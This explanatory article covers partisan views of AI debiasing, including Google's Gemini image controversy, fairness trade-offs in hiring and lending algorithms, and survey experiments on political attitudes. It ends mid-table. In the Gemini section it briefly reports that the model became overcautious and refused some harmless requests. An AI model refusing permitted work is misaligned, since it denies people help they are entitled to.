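# How partisanship shapes public judgement of AI debiasing, and what that means for the legitimacy of oversight

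## What does it mean to debias an AI system, and when is oversight legitimate?

Debiasing an AI system means changing the system, its data or its outputs to reduce political slant or unfair treatment of groups. Companies do this when they retrain or adjust a model, and governments push them towards or away from it through laws and purchasing rules. Most research on how the public judges these efforts comes from the United States, where opinion often splits by party. One well-known debiasing effort, Google's adjustment to the image generator in its Gemini chatbot, became a political quarrel in February 2024.

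### Google's Gemini images

Image generators learn from pictures collected online and tend to repeat the stereotypes in them. The internet holds more photographs of male doctors than of female ones, for example, and more of white chief executives than of executives of colour, as LAist reported. Before Gemini, concern about bias had helped persuade Google not to release a public demo of Imagen, a forerunner of the model behind Gemini's pictures, according to The Star's *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes ‘overcompensate’ for diversity* (2024).

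Google tried to correct for bias in Gemini by adding hidden instructions to every request for a picture, directing the model to make the people in it more diverse. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI had demonstrated a similar technique in July 2022, and journalists had noticed one in Meta's image generator in December 2023.

The added text also affected requests for historical groups whose race or sex was already known. Users received images of female popes and Black German soldiers of the 1940s. The Washington Examiner's *Google apologizes for AI bot generating inaccurate images of ‘diverse’ historical figures* described images of the Founding Fathers as Black, Native American or Asian. But results varied. A screenshot from 21 February in Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* shows the Founding Fathers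 as almost entirely white men in wigs.

Google stopped Gemini from drawing people about three weeks after the launch. Its senior vice president Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, blamed two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests. Raghavan defended the original aim because Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably does not want players of a single ethnicity. But a request for a white veterinarian with a dog should produce exactly that.

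Conservative users, joined by Elon Musk, had already taken the pictures as proof that Google was "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The episode was unusually easy to use politically because anyone could see the error without statistics, the instruction behind it was hidden, and Google admitted the mistake. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the AI models that federal agencies buy (Federal Register, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*). Without naming Google, the order cited a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. It also listed "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it called a destructive ideology.

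In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) drew a more technical lesson from the same period. Attempts to correct image generators had failed in two ways, with some tools still leaving diversity out and others inserting it where it did not belong. Baum and Villasenor left open whether rewriting prompts would be enough, and whether developers could directly address the lack of diversity in the training data.

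### Four activities that public debate runs together

Google tried to equalise results between social groups, in this case how often each group appears in pictures. An employer who adjusts a hiring tool so that it selects more women is also trying to equalise results. Reducing political slant instead means changing a model so that its answers on, say, taxes or abortion lean less to one side. In content moderation, a platform removes, labels or demotes what people post. A bias audit is a structured test, often by an outside party, of whether a system's results differ between groups. The audit doesn't itself change the system, and the owner may leave any gap it finds in place.

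These activities are easy to conflate. Google had adjusted how groups were represented, and the executive order treated that adjustment as political ideology. Someone could reasonably object to Google's hidden text but still want audits of hiring software, or support both but want platforms to leave users' posts alone.

Group gaps and political slant also require different evidence. An auditor can count how many women applied and how many the tool selected, but to measure slant a researcher needs a standard for what a neutral answer looks like, and the parties may not share one. The categories overlap when software treats people differently because of their politics. Peters (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, imagines a conservative who applies to run an AI company in Silicon Valley. Few conservatives appear in the records of past hires there, so a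 tool trained on those records could give the applicant a lower score. Peters argues that such bias is harder to notice and remove than racial or gender bias, because democratic societies have strong norms against those biases and much weaker ones against political bias.

### One hiring tool, three responses

Even within the first activity, equalising results between groups, people can mean incompatible things by "fair". Suppose an employer has 80 openings and uses software to score applicants. The software selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

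The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has long had a rule of thumb for such figures. Under guidelines from 1978, which the EEOC (2024) still had on its books, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. With 50 people selected from group A, group B would need 40 to reach that ratio, and it falls well short. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are tiny. If the tool had selected 5 of 10 applicants from A and 3 of 10 from B, the ratio would again be 0.6, but chance could easily explain a difference of two people. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a hundred. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) gave nonbinding advice on how to assess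 adverse impact when the selection tool uses AI.

A low ratio does not by itself establish illegal discrimination. American employment law recognises two kinds, according to the National Law Review. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of their group. Disparate impact means that a rule applied equally to everyone produces worse results for one group, and an employer can be liable for it without intending harm. The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disadvantaged Black applicants and employees.

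A disparate-impact case today has three steps. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes the gap. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would produce a smaller gap.

The Justice Department and defenders of the older reading now disagree about how far this liability should reach. The former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) defends the older reading in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. The four-fifths guideline itself may not last. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a plan to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review gave January 2027 as the projected effective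 date.

To compare the employer's options, suppose also that 50 of the applicants in group A and 40 in group B are capable, meaning they would do the job well. The tool finds only some of them. The figures below are invented but consistent with one another.

| Response | Selected (A / B) | Impact ratio | Selected people who do the job well (A / B) | Capable applicants selected (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
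| Leave the tool alone | 50 / 30 | 0.60 | 80% / 80% | 80% / 60% |
| Remove stand-in features | 45 / 35 | 0.78 | 76% / 77% | 68% / 67.5% |
| Set different thresholds | 40 / 40 | 1.00 | 85% / 72.5% | 68% / 72.5% |

If the employer doesn't adjust the tool, everyone faces the same cutoff, and a selected applicant is equally likely to succeed whichever group they come from. That is fair if fairness means treating equal scores equally. But a capable applicant from group B has a 60% chance of selection, compared with 80% for one from group A, which is unfair if fairness means giving equally capable people equal chances.

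Deleting the "race" or "sex" column achieves little, as Peters explains, because the software can pick up the same pattern from other details that stand in for group membership, such as a postcode. The employer therefore has to remove some of those details as well. In the example, this almost closes the gap between capable applicants in the two groups, but the impact ratio remains below 0.8. Because the postcode also carried a little real information about performance, the employer ends up with 61 good workers instead of the 64 it would have found with the unmodified tool. Some critics would also call the change itself unfair. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to shift the racial balance.

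With different thresholds, the employer raises the cutoff for group A and lowers it for group B until 40 applicants from each get through. Selection rates are now equal, so the result is perfectly fair by that definition. But two applicants with the same score can get different answers because of their group, which is a clear case of disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers to use different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests. An affirmative algorithm is also defined by giving priority to members of historically disadvantaged groups, and liberals and conservatives differ on this idea.

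Better software would not remove the conflict, even if it never made a mistake. In each group,

share of selected people who do well = (share of applicants who are capable × chance that a capable applicant is selected) ÷ selection rate.

For the untouched tool, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 in group A and 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 0.8 in group B. Because the share of capable applicants differs between the groups (0.5 against 0.4), the other three quantities cannot all be equal across them. If the employer equalises between the groups both the success rate of those selected and the chance that a capable applicant is selected, the impact ratio is 0.8, not 1.

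The employer also can't be sure of the figures for capable applicants, because in practice they come from past judgements. Peters lists three possible problems with the records behind a tool: managers may have marked down good candidates out of prejudice, the sample may leave some groups out, or accurate records may reflect an unequal society. Someone who suspects that the records are prejudiced will doubt that group B has fewer capable applicants, and will see less to lose in changing the tool.

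Employers faced this dilemma before AI entered hiring. In New Haven, Connecticut, white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. As the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, the Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

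### Perceived legitimacy

The choice among the three responses can't be settled by calculation, so an employer, a regulator, a court or perhaps an outside auditor has to make it. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and should be accepted even when they dislike the result. A survey that finds Republicans happy with a ruling that favours Republicans measures agreement with the ruling rather than perceived legitimacy. To measure perceived legitimacy, researchers have to ask people who disliked the outcome whether they would still abide by it and leave the same body in charge.

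Whether an oversight body deserves acceptance is a separate question from whether people accept it. An auditor secretly paid by the software's vendor may be widely trusted without deserving it. An agency that stays within the powers Congress gave it, publishes its reasons and allows appeals has a good claim to acceptance, even if half the country distrusts it. Philosophers disagree about what grounds such a claim (candidates include consent, fair procedure and good results), and opinion polls cannot settle that.

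A legitimate body can also be wrong. A properly appointed regulator might order an employer to correct the gap of 5 against 3 that arose by chance, while a blogger with no authority reads the same figures correctly. In the Gemini case, Google and its critics agreed that the pictures were wrong, but that did not settle whether a company may adjust pictures of people for social ends, or who should check such adjustments.

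When opinion divides by party, an overall average is a poor measure of perceived legitimacy. If 60% of the public accept an auditor, acceptance may be 60% in each of two equally large parties, or 90% in one and 30% in the other. In the second case, the auditor's authority would probably not survive a change of government.

### Why partisans can read the same facts differently

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion that one's group or interests favour. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) summarises a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies, which gave mixed results on whether it deters crime. Each side accepted the findings it liked without question and noticed flaws of method mainly in the others, and the two sides ended further apart than they began. A partisan shown the impact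 ratio of 0.6 could likewise ask about sample size only when the answer might help defend the conclusion they prefer. This pattern does not prove a motive, however, because a person with good earlier reasons for a belief may sensibly look harder at a study that contradicts it. An experiment therefore has to separate what people want to be true from what they already had reason to think.

The hostile media effect is the tendency of committed partisans to see even-handed coverage as biased against their own side. Vallone and colleagues showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. On a scale from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour), with 5 as fair, the 68 pro-Israeli students gave an average of 2.9 and the 27 pro-Arab students 6.7. The two groups also remembered the coverage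 differently, with the pro-Israeli students recalling 16% of references to Israel as favourable and the pro-Arab students 42%. These differences in recall did not fully explain the gap in ratings, which remained after the researchers adjusted for them. Partisans who considered themselves better informed saw more bias against their side. But the effect depends on strong feelings. When the same researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate articles after the 1980 election, few still cared much and no general pattern appeared.

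If the effect carries over from television news to AI, a model could pass a careful test of neutrality and both parties could still see it as slanted against them. Some complaints could still be right. Vallone and colleagues allowed that the media are presumably sometimes biased, and Gemini's critics were right that the pictures were false. Asking neutral people to judge is an imperfect solution. The 49 students without a side gave an average rating of 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli view, but the better-informed among them were about midway between the two camps.

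## Do liberals and conservatives want the same kind of algorithmic fairness?

People may object to debiasing because it helps the other side, or because they have a different idea of what fairness requires. Several American studies are relevant to the second reason because their questions about algorithms don't mention any party or politician. In these studies, liberals and conservatives both approve of software that treats similar people alike whatever their group. They disagree about what to do when such software still produces unequal results, especially if correcting those results favours some groups or makes the software less accurate.

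### Affirmative algorithms

Affirmative algorithms go beyond evening out results between groups. They favour historically disadvantaged groups to make up for past injustice. Their supporters argue that a tool can treat everyone alike today and still pass on the effects of old discrimination. A court could, for example, lower the risk scores of defendants from groups that the police have targeted too heavily, and a lender could aim loans at people whom earlier housing policies shut out. Opponents see this preference as discrimination against everyone else.

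*Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) argues that American courts would probably treat many ordinary fairness methods as affirmative action. A lender that sets different credit-score cutoffs for different racial groups is doing much the same as the University of Michigan, which once gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 extra points on a 150-point admissions scale. The Supreme Court struck down that system in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). Ho and Xiang read this and later cases as turning against giving race any formal weight, whatever the purpose.

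They also showed why a tool might need to know someone's group. Suppose a technology company predicts job performance partly from the number of optional computer science courses an applicant took. If minority students avoided those courses because they felt unwelcome, the number is a poor measure of their ability, and a tool without data on group membership will turn away strong minority applicants. A tool with that data may be both fairer and more accurate. Using group membership therefore doesn't always mean favouring anyone, but Ho and Xiang doubted that courts would accept the distinction. They thought cases on government contracts offered a better legal basis. Those cases allow a public body to use race to remedy discrimination it was responsible for, if it has strong evidence and keeps the remedy in proportion.

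### Two experiments on hiring and bail

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) tested what ordinary Americans think of the idea. Its participants came from Prolific, an online survey panel. In one experiment, 598 people read about an algorithm that recommends which job applicants to interview, and in the other, 595 read about one that recommends which defendants to release on bail. Both algorithms had learned from past human decisions.

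Each participant saw one of four versions:

- The **equal-treatment** algorithm (which the study calls "fair") was equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their group.
- The **affirmative** algorithm was more likely to recommend people from historically marginalised groups than similar people from other groups.
- The **discriminatory** algorithm was more likely to recommend people from historically privileged groups.
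- The **control** version gave no information about how the algorithm treated groups.

The descriptions did not name any particular group and avoided the words "affirmative" and "discriminatory". Participants rated the algorithm's fairness and their trust in it from 0 to 6. They rated its objectivity and their support for it from -3 to 3.

Lima and colleagues also varied what participants did beforehand. Some read two paragraphs about how companies or courts had long discriminated against marginalised groups, then rated how fair hiring or bail decisions are. Others only gave the rating, and the rest did neither.

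In Lima and colleagues' experiments, the type of algorithm substantially affected participants' ratings. It had a partial eta squared of 0.14 to 0.19 in hiring and 0.16 to 0.24 in bail, depending on the measure. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors in the analysis are set aside. Participants rated equal treatment highest in both experiments. In hiring, they rated the affirmative algorithm's fairness 1.2 points below that of the equal-treatment algorithm and 0.9 points above that of the discriminatory one. In bail, they rated it 2.0 points below the equal-treatment algorithm and about as low as the discriminatory one.

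In hiring, political leaning did not predict what people thought of the equal-treatment algorithm. The more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm, and the lower they rated the discriminatory one on every measure. But these differences were small. The interaction between politics and algorithm type had a partial eta squared of 0.02 for fairness, trust and objectivity and 0.03 for support.

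Lima and colleagues conclude that conservatives rated affirmative algorithms as negatively as discriminatory ones, while liberals rated them as positively as equal-treatment ones. Their statistical tables support the claim about conservatives better than the claim about liberals. The table below combines the average gaps in ratings between the hiring algorithms and the study's estimates of how those gaps change with political leaning. The last two columns are approximate and assume, as the study's model does, that ratings change at a steady rate across the political scale.

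| Gap in ratings, in points | Average participant | Most conservative | Most liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness: equal treatment over affirmative | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Fairness: affirmative over discriminatory | 0.9 | -0.2 | 1.5 |
| Support: equal treatment over affirmative | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Support: affirmative over discriminatory | 1.1 | -0.3 | 1.9 |

Conservatives rated the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms about the same, while liberals saw a large difference between them. But the most liberal and most conservative participants both rated the affirmative algorithm less fair than the equal-treatment one, by about the same amount. The effect of politics on ratings did not differ significantly between the affirmative and equal-treatment algorithms on any of the four measures. The experiment is therefore good evidence that liberals and conservatives disagree about whether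 favouring the marginalised is as bad as favouring the privileged, but much weaker evidence that liberals like an affirmative algorithm as much as an equal-treatment one.

In the bail experiment, politics did not significantly change how people rated one type of algorithm relative to another, but the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Lima and colleagues planned their samples to detect an interaction of 0.04, which is larger than any political effect they found. The pattern also looked similar to the one in hiring, and for trust and objectivity it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06 and 0.07).

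In the bail scenario, participants who were not White rated the affirmative algorithm 0.8 points fairer than White participants did and supported it 0.9 points more. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other bail algorithms or on any of the hiring algorithms. Lima and colleagues suggest that bail brings race to mind more than hiring does, because American debates about criminal justice so often concern it. The paper's averages imply that participants who were not White still rated the affirmative bail algorithm roughly 1.4 points less fair than the equal-treatment one, although the paper says they favoured the two equally.

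Telling people about past discrimination had no significant effect on their views of any algorithm. The bail result is quite informative, because the two paragraphs about discrimination did change participants' views of bail itself. Readers rated bail decisions about 0.6 points less fair than participants who only gave a rating, yet they were no keener on an algorithm that would favour the marginalised. The hiring test was weaker, because the paragraphs made people see hiring procedures as slightly less fair but did not significantly change their other judgements of hiring. Lima and colleagues also recruited the participants who read the hiring paragraphs a week after the others, so this comparison wasn't fully randomised.

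The participants leaned slightly liberal, and two-thirds were White. The wording may also have affected their answers, because they read that the algorithm "was found to be" prioritising marginalised groups, which sounds more like an accidental fault than a deliberate remedy. A company that announced such a policy and gave its reasons might get a better or worse response.

### Do the two sides disagree about who is disadvantaged?

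Lima and colleagues attribute the political split to differing beliefs about who is marginalised. Someone who thinks no group is at a special disadvantage has little reason to see an affirmative algorithm as a remedy, and will probably see it as favouritism.

*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, a moral psychology paper by Womick, Kubin and colleagues, reports twelve studies of "assumptions of vulnerability", or beliefs about who is especially open to harm and mistreatment. These beliefs explained the link between ideology and moral judgement, usually better than the rival theory that the two sides have different moral foundations. According to the paper's abstract, liberals tend to divide the world into groups that are vulnerable and groups that are not, while conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread.

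To see whether this applied to algorithms, Lima and colleagues asked participants which historically marginalised groups in their country came to mind. About 82% mentioned racial or ethnic groups, 23% mentioned women or men, 16% people on low incomes and 13% LGBTQ+ people. Liberals named more of these groups. Each step towards the liberal end of the five-point political scale raised the odds of naming a racial group by about 59% in the hiring experiment and 53% in the bail experiment. In the hiring experiment, each step also roughly doubled the odds of naming LGBTQ+ people. The paper also reports that liberals in the hiring experiment were more likely to name low-income groups, but its regression table shows no such effect.

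These results are consistent with the explanation but do not establish it. Liberals named more groups and supported affirmative hiring algorithms more, but Lima and colleagues do not report whether the people who named more groups were themselves more supportive. A direct test would compare people with the same politics who differ in whom they see as marginalised.

Other results in the same study fit less well. Politics predicted who participants saw as marginalised almost as strongly in bail as in hiring, but it did not significantly predict their view of the affirmative bail algorithm. In hiring, participants who were not men had about three times the odds of men of naming a group defined by sex, but how participants rated the types of algorithm relative to one another did not differ significantly by gender. Participants may have pictured race when they read about "marginalised groups",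 since most of them named it. Most participants named racial minorities as marginalised, yet participants on average still preferred equal treatment. Many people apparently accept that a group has suffered discrimination but do not want an algorithm to favour it.

Whether beliefs about vulnerability can change matters for policy. Womick and colleagues shifted these beliefs experimentally, and moral judgements changed as a result. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, a co-author, told Buffalo Insights, a university publication, that messages or education highlighting how vulnerable someone is might do more to ease political conflict than trying to change people's values. Lima and colleagues' null result is a reason for caution, though the paragraphs they used were impersonal and named no group. They suggest trying accounts of personal experience instead, which earlier research found better than facts at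 bridging political divides.

### When equal results make the software less accurate

Participants in those experiments judged one algorithm at a time, and nobody told them that equal treatment might have a drawback. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) had people choose between two algorithms. The equal-treatment algorithm, which leaves characteristics such as race and sex out of its inputs, was more accurate overall but made more mistakes about one group. The equal-impact algorithm reduced that disparity but was less accurate overall.

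The employer with the biased hiring tool faced the same conflict. Mourali and colleagues illustrate it with an invented lender. With a single cutoff, the lender approves 83% of reliable borrowers in the regular group and 60% of those in the protected group, and it classifies 70% of all applicants correctly. Lowering the cutoff for everyone raises approval of reliable borrowers in the protected group to 80% but reduces accuracy to 55%. Lowering it only for the protected group reduces accuracy less, to 65%, but that is disparate treatment and may be illegal.

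The main study by Mourali and colleagues was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary the features of each option at random to estimate how much each feature matters. In August 2023, a sample of 1,975 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity, made 12 choices each about loans, insurance and healthcare. Participants picked the equal-impact algorithm in 53.5% of cases.

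Accuracy mattered most. People chose the equal-impact algorithm 65% of the time when it was 5 percentage points less accurate, 56% at 10 points and 39% at 20 points. They chose it more often as equal treatment became more unfair. When equal treatment made the disadvantaged group 5% more likely to be misclassified, 47% of choices went to equal impact, rising to 53% at a gap of 10% and 61% at a gap of 20%. Who was disadvantaged made little difference. Support for equal impact was 56% when the disadvantaged group was people of colour, 53% when it was women and 52% when it was people with disabilities.

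Mourali and colleagues estimate that a Democrat would choose equal impact over equal treatment 66% of the time, an independent 54% and a Republican 33%. Democrats preferred equal treatment only when equal impact would reduce accuracy by 20 points. Republicans were evenly split when it would reduce accuracy by 5 points, and otherwise preferred equal treatment. They did so even at the widest gap between groups, so the results do not support the suggestion in the article's discussion that conservatives came to favour equal impact once the inequality was large enough.

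A larger loss of accuracy reduced support for equal impact by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans. A larger disadvantage increased support in both parties, though less among Republicans. People who cared only about applying the same rule to everyone would ignore both factors, and people who cared only about equal results would ignore accuracy. Most people seem to weigh both, though the two parties start from different positions.

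Percentages can be hard to picture, so Mourali and colleagues ran a second experiment about loans that used numbers of people. They kept only the 594 participants who passed a comprehension check. In the version with the widest gap, the equal-treatment algorithm wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the equal-impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of each, ten fewer women but ten more men. Support for equal impact dropped more steeply than before, from 83% when it lowered accuracy by 2 points to 68% at 5 points, 38% at 10 and 15% at 15. The party split hardly changed, with support at 66% among Democrats and 34% among Republicans, but independents (41%) were now closer to Republicans.

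These results also count against the view that the dispute is mainly about who is disadvantaged. Participants knew which group the equal-treatment algorithm harmed and by how much, yet the parties disagreed by 33 percentage points. Beliefs about fair distribution also seem to matter. People who thought society should share things equally or according to need tended to choose equal impact. Those who thought rewards should follow effort, or who accepted advantages based on social background or past status, tended to choose equal treatment. Differing views of vulnerability could still explain part of the gap, because someone can accept that an algorithm makes more mistakes about women without believing that women are disadvantaged in general.

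The choices were hypothetical, and the names "equal treatment" and "equal impact" may themselves have appealed to different political camps. Participants did not learn how the equal-impact algorithm achieved its result. A Republican might accept dropping a misleading postcode from the data but reject separate cutoffs for men and women, although both would count as equal impact in this study.

### Support in surveys

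Surveys that leave out such choices find much more agreement. For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany to rate how important various features were when they chose an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The survey took place in March 2024, shortly after the dispute over Gemini's pictures.

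| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safety (preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content) | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans rated reducing bias almost as highly as safety. They gave much lower ratings to AI that presents "an aspirational view of society", which is closer to what Gemini's critics accused Google of attempting. The item on bias described efforts to make sure that different groups receive fair and equitable treatment, but did not mention how a company would do this or what the downsides might be.

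Political differences appeared even with this mild wording. People on the left were more supportive of reducing bias in both countries, and supporters of the Democrats and the German Greens rated all four features as more important than other people did. For reducing bias, the party difference was larger in Germany than in the United States. This is some evidence that the divide isn't peculiar to America, although comparing one party's supporters with everyone else means something different in Germany, which has several large parties, than in a two-party system.

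Research on related policies also suggests that some American findings may apply in Europe. *Understanding public support for workplace diversity and antidiscrimination policies in Europe* found that women and members of ethnic minorities supported such policies more than men and members of the majority did, as in the United States. The law differs, however. Lima and colleagues think an affirmative algorithm like theirs would probably be illegal in the United States, after court rulings against affirmative action in university admissions, but might be easier to justify under European Union law.

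A newer poll, from May 2026, asked Americans about legal duties. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy coalition, ran it with the firm Voss Research and Strategy. The online survey covered 1,000 adults, with extra respondents from several minority groups. Its margin of error was about 3 points overall and larger for each party.

| Policy | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
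|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate by race, gender or disability | 75% | 81% | 77% | 72% |
| Prevent uses of AI that would discriminate by income, race or gender | 73% | 82% | 74% | 66% |
| Test AI for racial and gender bias before its use in hiring, housing and lending | 66% | 74% | 66% | 62% |

A majority of Republicans backed all three, and their support for requiring proof that a system doesn't discriminate was only 9 points below that of Democrats. But 43% of Republicans were strongly in favour of that requirement, compared with 63% of Democrats. The sponsor wants such rules, and respondents had little reason to say no, since the questions didn't mention the cost to companies or what should happen when a test finds a gap. Even so, majorities of this size make it hard to argue that Republican voters reject the whole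 idea of checking AI for discrimination.

### Why agreement on the principle leaves the remedy open

People agree to fairness more readily when they don't have to give anything up for it, which is one reason surveys and experiments differ. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, ran a conjoint experiment about bail and bank loans, with more than 4,000 participants in each setting. Participants compared human and algorithmic decision-makers that differed in how often they wrongly jailed people or wrongly refused them loans. The researchers told participants that unequal error rates between racial groups raise concerns about discrimination.

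Asked directly about bail, 26% of participants said fairness was their top priority, compared with 20% for avoiding wrongful detention. But their choices suggested that avoiding wrongful detention mattered more to them. On average, they valued removing a 20-point racial gap in wrongful detention about as much as lowering the rate for both groups by 3 points. Some may have given the answer that sounded respectable, or they may care about fairness in principle but less so in a particular case. Participants also gave more weight to wrongly jailing or refusing a minority applicant than to making the same mistake about a white one. This difference was especially large among Democrats. Republicans cared about wrongful decisions but gave no extra weight to those that fell on minorities.

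Republicans and Democrats can also mean different things by "discrimination". A Republican who wants companies to prove that their AI does not discriminate may want to forbid affirmative algorithms, among other things. A Democrat who wants the same proof may be thinking of tools that reject too many Black applicants, and may want an exception for tools that favour Black applicants. Both would answer yes to the Leadership Conference's question, but they would take opposite sides on a clause like the one in Colorado's law that exempted the use of AI to redress past discrimination.

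People also react differently to a policy when it names a racial group. In older American data cited in *Reducing Racial Inequities in Health*, 70% of white respondents supported tax breaks for businesses that moved to poor areas with high unemployment, but only 43% did when the question described the places as "largely black areas". A remedy defined by need may therefore win support from people who would reject one defined by race, even if both remedies would benefit many of the same people.

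Finally, whether someone wants to correct a gap depends on what they think caused it. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about an AI system that detects cancer in patients of two unnamed races. Participants preferred a final system that was equally accurate for both races when separate models for each race worked equally well, or when they had no information about how well those models worked. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer to leave the difference in place, but less often if it seemed to come from lopsided data. The result is only suggestive, because participants were recruited mostly through university mailing lists and professional groups, but it fits the dispute over hiring tools, where people's view of a correction depends partly on whether they trust the training records.

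The corrections that are easiest to defend across party lines are likely to be those that reduce accuracy only slightly and address a large gap with an identifiable cause in the data. In Mourali and colleagues' main experiment, Republicans were evenly split on equal impact when it lowered accuracy by 5 points, and Democrats stopped supporting it when the loss reached 20 points.

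## Do people judge bias by which side it hurts?

Party differences over affirmative and equal-impact algorithms could come from different principles, each applied to everyone. They could also come from a double standard, where people object strongly to bias that hurts their own side but tolerate the same bias when it helps. Regulators can deal more easily with differences in principle, because people with different values may still agree on a compromise. People with a double standard will support or attack an audit depending on which side its findings favor.

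### How to tell a double standard from a difference in values

Suppose an investigation finds that a platform hid one side's news stories, and researchers ask people whether the platform should have to change. The invented figures below show the share who say yes.

| | Bias hurts conservatives | Bias hurts liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Different values: liberals | 50% | 50% |
| Different values: conservatives | 80% | 80% |
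| Double standard: liberals | 50% | 80% |
| Double standard: conservatives | 80% | 50% |

In the first two rows, conservatives are stricter about bias whichever side it hurts, while in the last two, each side is strict only when it is the one hurt. A researcher who asks only about bias against conservatives will get 50% and 80% in both cases, so one real scandal can't show which pattern is right. To tell them apart, the researcher has to keep the act the same and change the victim.

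In a 2003 experiment, Democrats and Republicans read about identical welfare policies, described as having the support of most members of Congress from one party or the other. Both groups liked a policy more when their own party was said to back it. Psychologists call this a matched-information design. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments of this kind, with more than 18,000 participants. The average correlation between people's ratings of the information and whether it suited their side was 0.245, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings. The correlation was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

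Two critics, Baron and Jost, replied that reasonable prior beliefs could explain these results without any bias. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, says that

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Take someone who thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that a chatbot leans left. They then read a careful study whose result is three times as probable if the chatbot is neutral, so the likelihood ratio is 1/3 and the new odds are 4 to 3. This person still thinks the chatbot leans left, without any bias in their reasoning. The trouble starts if they call the study careless because they dislike its result, since they are then using their belief to set the likelihood ratio as well. Nothing could ever change their mind.

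In their reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto and colleagues explain that they left out experiments that measured only people's general beliefs afterwards. They kept those in which people judged the information itself and the two versions were almost identical. This answers the objection well for ratings of a study's methods but less well for ratings of policies, because a Democrat who knows little about welfare can sensibly take other Democrats' support for a welfare policy as a sign that it suits them.

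A test for double standards must also keep the moral question the same when it changes the victim. Liberals who preferred an affirmative algorithm to a discriminatory one in experiments by Lima and colleagues were not necessarily applying a double standard. They may believe that past injustice justifies favouring one group and not the other. Political bias makes for a cleaner test because hiding conservative news and hiding liberal news are easier to treat as equivalent.

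### The allegations against Facebook

In May 2016 the website Gizmodo published a former Facebook worker's claim that staff routinely kept conservative stories out of the network's "trending" news section. Facebook denied the claim. Within two weeks the company said that its own investigation had found no evidence of bias, but that it would still rely less on human judgement to run the feature.

Later that month, Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan surveyed 196 Americans about the dispute for *When do we care about political neutrality?* (2018). Liberals believed the allegations less than conservatives did (an average of 2.6 versus 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5). The researchers then asked everyone to suppose that the allegations were true, so that both sides would react to the same facts. The brackets below give 95% confidence intervals.

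| If the allegations were true | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
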